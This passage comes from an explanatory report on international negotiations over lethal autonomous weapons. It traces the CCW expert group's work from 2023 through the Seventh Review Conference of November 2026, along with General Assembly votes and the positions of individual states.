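At the group's first session under the new mandate, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), an observer, called the mandate "a concrete step which moves the discussion forward". The GCSP (2024) wanted states to use the work on elements to specify what human control requires. It warned that they might otherwise settle for "nominal" control, in which a person formally approves an attack without the time or understanding to question the machine's suggestion.

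Varella and Acheson thought the "heavily caveated" wording was meant to give "an illusion of moving closer to negotiations". They argued that after ten years of talks, only a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument would count as meaningful progress. They expected militarily powerful states to keep using the consensus rule as a veto, and wanted the work to continue in the General Assembly.

The mandate kept the ten days a year and the consensus rule, as Acheson had expected, but it changed the group's task by requiring a specific product. It also ran until the Review Conference, whereas the two previous mandates had each covered a single year. The group therefore did not have to argue over its renewal every year, and a chair could develop one text over several sessions.

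The critics' point about the veto still holds, because the parties changed what the group should write without making it easier for the group to agree. It is harder to establish whether anyone designed the mandate to create an illusion, since the negotiations took place in private. The caveats are also what one would expect from a compromise between Russia and the many states that wanted a treaty.

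### The Assembly vote of 22 December

The General Assembly took up most of the First Committee's drafts on 4 December. It postponed six, including the one on autonomous weapons, so that its budget committee could examine their costs, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts 56 First Committee Texts*. It adopted the autonomous weapons resolution on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions.

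Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). The eight states that had abstained in November abstained again, joined by Niger, which had opposed the draft in committee, and by Madagascar and South Sudan, which had supported it. Votes in favour fell from 164 to 152, mostly because 26 of the 193 members did not vote, compared with 16 in November.

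China, India, Iran, Israel and Turkey all opposed the resolution or abstained. Human Rights Watch noted that these countries had been investing heavily in military artificial intelligence and related technologies to develop autonomous weapons. The large majority that supported the resolution therefore did not include several countries whose weapons a treaty would need to cover.

### Geneva and New York compared

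All 193 UN members can vote in the Assembly. The CCW has about two-thirds as many parties, and 91 of them attended the November meeting. But two CCW parties, the State of Palestine and the Holy See, can block a decision in the CCW and have no vote in the Assembly. Palestine, which had sponsored the proposed Protocol VI, would lose its formal say if the process moved there.

The decision rules matter more. In Geneva, where the parties decide by consensus, Russia alone kept them from confirming their rules of procedure. Two weeks earlier in New York, where a majority decides, Russia was one of five states that voted against the resolution and could not stop it. But a majority cannot bind the states it outvotes, and a treaty binds only the states that join it.

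Another First Committee vote on 1 November illustrates the risk. Supporters of a ban on cluster munitions had negotiated their convention outside the CCW, which has never agreed on a protocol on these weapons. A resolution on the convention passed with 139 votes. Russia voted against it, and 35 countries abstained, including Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and the United States. Brazil said that it had stayed out of the negotiations because a parallel process would not strengthen the CCW, and that the resulting convention had serious loopholes. The value of such a treaty depends on how far it influences countries that do not join.

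Drafting a treaty in the Assembly would avoid one of these difficulties, the complaint by Egypt, Iran and Pakistan that states had negotiated the cluster munitions convention outside the United Nations. But states might still object to a treaty adopted without consensus. Cuba and Iran objected to the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international arms transfers, because states had adopted it by a vote.

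The Assembly's resolution also covers a wider range of subjects than the GGE's mandate. The GGE works within a convention on the law of armed conflict, and its mandate calls for "legal, military, and technological" expertise. In resolution 78/241 the Assembly asked for humanitarian, security and ethical perspectives as well, and for views on the role of humans in the use of force. It also affirmed that human rights law applies, which matters for policing and border control as well as war. Human Rights Watch argued that the Assembly could give more attention to issues that the Geneva talks had overlooked, including ethics, proliferation and regional stability. This wider agenda brought in more of the arguments for a treaty, but it could also make agreement harder, because India, Iran and Russia objected to parts of it.

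The two bodies had also asked for different things. The GGE was to write elements of an instrument, but any single party could block them. The Secretary-General was to compile a report, which needed nobody's consent but would contain opinions instead of agreed rules. The new agenda item allowed governments to return to the subject in New York in the autumn of 2024, after the GGE's first two sessions under the new mandate.

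## What the mandate produced, 2024 to November 2026

The expert group started work on its new mandate in March 2024. The mandate had assigned the chair to the Eastern European Group, but the Dutch disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, led the group through to its final report in 2026. He held many informal consultations between formal sessions. He later described the work to the Review Conference's preparatory committee, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

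### How the rolling text grew

During the second session of 2024, in den Bosch proposed a "rolling text", a draft set of elements that he compiled from states' proposals and the group's earlier conclusions. He revised it repeatedly over the next two years. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a version from November 2024, changes to three sections during the March 2025 session, and a full update in May.

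The paragraph characterizing the weapons was hard to settle. In September 2025, in den Bosch circulated new wording for it on two consecutive days. According to UNODA, he was still offering suggestions on it on 31 August 2026, when the group's last session opened.

At the September 2025 session, Brazil read a statement for 42 states, which Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) then submitted as a working paper. The signatories said they were ready to start negotiations under the convention, with the rolling text as the starting point. They thought the group could resolve its remaining differences before the mandate ended, and that negotiators could deal with anything left over. The closing appeal referred only to negotiations, without specifying a binding protocol. The statement still changed the debate, because treaty supporters had earlier brought rival drafts and many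 of them now accepted a text that the United States and Russia had also helped to shape.

### The text of December 2025

The GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed to most of the text dated 18 December 2025, on the understanding that no part was final until the whole text was. The text characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, so the warship's defence gun would qualify even though its crew chose the missile profile it looks for. A weapon that only damages objects can also count as "lethal". The text allows states to exclude certain types of system later.

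Much of what the group had cut from Damico's draft in May 2023 returned in some form.

| Subject | Adopted report of May 2023 | Text of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Characterization | None | Systems that identify, select and engage targets without an operator intervening |
| Effects of an attack | No specific prohibition | States must not use the weapons if they cannot anticipate and limit the effects, as IHL requires in the circumstances |
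| Deactivation | None | States should ensure timely deactivation, a self-destruct or similar mechanism, or both |
| Accountability | Training only, when necessary | States must ensure individual accountability, and have ways to investigate and report possible violations |
| Bias | None | States should act against bias in data and against automation bias |
| Predictability | None | Not restored by name, but commanders and operators should understand the weapon's limits and likely effects |

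The prohibition on effects that users cannot anticipate and limit is the most important of these. Under it, a navy could launch the hypothetical munition from the discussion of the May report over open sea but not over a town. The group also kept the prohibition that critics had called a tautology and restored the two examples it had dropped in 2023.

Other clauses went beyond Damico's draft. States would have to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully, apart from small numbers for training and countermeasures. This obligation partly addressed Sri Lanka's complaint that the 2023 draft did not prohibit development, but it would not apply to the munition, which has a lawful use at sea.

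On the human role, the group settled on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase joins the American term to the one most states preferred, and "context-appropriate" leaves the required degree open. The text is more specific about how states should achieve it:

- They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own.
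- They should prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during use.
- They should confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and "restrict their use to military objects".

Read literally, the last measure would keep these weapons from targeting people, because a soldier is not an object. But the measure is only a recommendation, and the text's prohibitions protect civilians without addressing weapons aimed at combatants.

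In den Bosch discussed the draft with delegations and observers in January 2026. Reaching Critical Will reports that some participants wanted to restore earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. In den Bosch asked delegations not to introduce new ideas because he hoped to send a finished text to the Review Conference in November. In an interview that bdnews24 (2026) published in March, he warned that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

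According to the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), Belgium's delegation cautioned in March against a "consensus spree" in which states would delete paragraphs to reach agreement.

### The report of September 2026

In August the ICRC urged the group to adopt the draft report with all its elements, which it considered "a strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. The group adopted a shorter set of elements by consensus on 4 September. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister announced the agreement the next day, before the text was public.

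In den Bosch called the result "monumental". By his account, the elements include a characterization, prohibitions and regulations based on IHL, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. The group had therefore agreed on two things it had left out or barely described in 2023, the characterization and the human role. The American delegation singled out both advances and said a characterization had "long eluded" the group.

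Several delegations were less satisfied. Austria told the preparatory committee that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Panama regretted the lack of ethical considerations and of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control.

France supported the report but named subjects that still needed work:

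- legal reviews of weapons that a state has modified
- limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters
- the technical side of testing
- how to put accountability into practice

The December text had clauses on the first two, so the group evidently dropped them in the months that followed. Dropping the second matters most for weapons that learn during use, because a commander who approves an attack cannot judge parameters that the system may later change.

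Campaigners also objected that the report did not address weapons designed to strike people, and blamed the United States, Russia and their allies for weakening it, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. The December text did not explicitly prohibit such weapons either, so the last week's cuts do not fully explain the omission.

The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements, "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and decide by consensus on its future work. The group fulfilled the 2023 mandate but did not recommend negotiations.

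### The Assembly's work after 2023

The General Assembly continued its own work in parallel. The Secretary-General produced the report on states' views that it had requested in resolution 78/241, and in December 2024 the Assembly adopted a second resolution, 79/62, by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. That resolution led to informal consultations in New York in 2025, open to states that do not belong to the CCW. In den Bosch briefed the participants on the Geneva talks and welcomed those "new to the process" (*IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*).

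The Assembly did not turn these consultations into a negotiation. In the First Committee, 156 states supported the 2025 resolution, but Stop Killer Robots regretted that it merely encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying their form. The campaign described the resolution as an attempt to support the GGE without prejudging its outcome. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* records support for another resolution in autumn 2026. The Assembly kept the subject on its agenda and brought in more countries, but the resolutions' supporters were still waiting for the Review Conference to decide on a treaty.

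### Plans for a protocol

At the preparatory committee in September 2026, Austria and South Africa called for a mandate to negotiate. Austria argued that another round of deliberation would not resolve the outstanding issues. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument but was open to combining it with political commitments. Panama proposed limiting the group's meetings to five days a year if the parties only renewed the old mandate.

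Russia wanted the group to "remain a forum for discussions". It saw no convincing case for new restrictions, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and held that each state should choose its own forms of human control. India asked for enough time to continue deliberating and suggested that states use the group to compare how they apply the agreed elements at home. The United States praised the September report but said the group needed more time to work out how existing IHL applies.

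On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland published a proposed timetable under which an expert group would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol to that year's annual meeting. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, lists France, Germany and Italy among the signatories. It also reports that Russia, the United States and Israel opposed setting a timetable for a binding instrument.

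### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings. Russia had raised similar objections at the 2023 and 2024 annual meetings. The talks also excluded several non-party states, and on the last day the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair in protest.

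A clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states, led by Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, wanted to finish negotiations within a year. Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number favouring binding rules at 98. China and Iran, which had abstained on the Assembly's 2023 resolution, said they supported a protocol or were willing to consider one.

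Reports of the European positions are harder to reconcile. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), again summarising the Guardian, lists European states among those open to a protocol, but also says France, Germany and the United Kingdom preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany had signed the October call for a negotiating mandate, and France had said in September that it would accept any mandate that could win consensus. The two states may have been willing to negotiate while still preferring a non-binding result.

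The United States and Russia both opposed a commitment to binding rules, but diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering while the American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. The United States had reportedly proposed taking five years to work out a mandate. Russia's head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to agree to "negotiations" of any kind.

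The parties drafted the mandate in private. Løvold, who works for Lex International and favours a treaty, gives the most detailed account of how the wording changed.

| Time | Proposed wording |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
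| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing IHL, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | First a plain protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", then one without that presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
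| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions and restrictions |

The talks were due to end at 6 p.m. on Friday. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026) reports that Russia repeatedly took the floor to raise objections and propose minor amendments, and that Russian and American delegates gathered around Thöni as the deadline approached. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, urged states not to leave "with empty hands".

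By two in the morning, before the final dispute, supporters of a treaty had made their largest concession by giving up the commitment to a protocol and leaving the instrument's legal force open. Russia then objected to the remaining promise to negotiate and to the description of what the instrument would contain. Thöni partly confirmed this account in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and the parties had settled on "elaborate".

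### What the parties agreed

The conference ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report, the expert group will continue drafting until 2028, and the parties left it to the group to recommend whether the document should be legally binding.

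The 2022 mandate had already used the verb "elaborate", but the change in 2026 requires the group to produce the instrument itself, not only elements of one. This is a larger task than before, although the group could complete it with a political declaration.

Thöni said the agreement showed that "multilateral diplomacy can still deliver concrete results". He expected the process to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate, even though the parties had removed the reference to prohibitions and restrictions. The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a release quoted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

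Campaigners who had hoped for a treaty criticised the outcome. Stop Killer Robots said the mandate "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument", and Human Rights Watch's Verity Coyle warned that the technology was "racing ahead". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus rule for "an empty agreement".

States already have an agreed characterization and a set of elements to draft from, so "empty" overstates the case. The criticism of the consensus rule is stronger. The expert group needs consensus to recommend a binding instrument, and the parties need consensus again to adopt a protocol. Russia or the United States could therefore accept two years of drafting and still prevent a treaty. If either does, the supporters will have made their concessions in November without getting binding rules in return.

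Løvold concluded that states serious about regulation must now go elsewhere. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, said governments can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. South Africa, which supports binding rules, had warned in September against moving the talks outside the CCW. South Korea and India had cautioned against splitting the work between forums. Panama had suggested looking at Article 8 of the CCW, which covers amendments and additional protocols, as another way forward.
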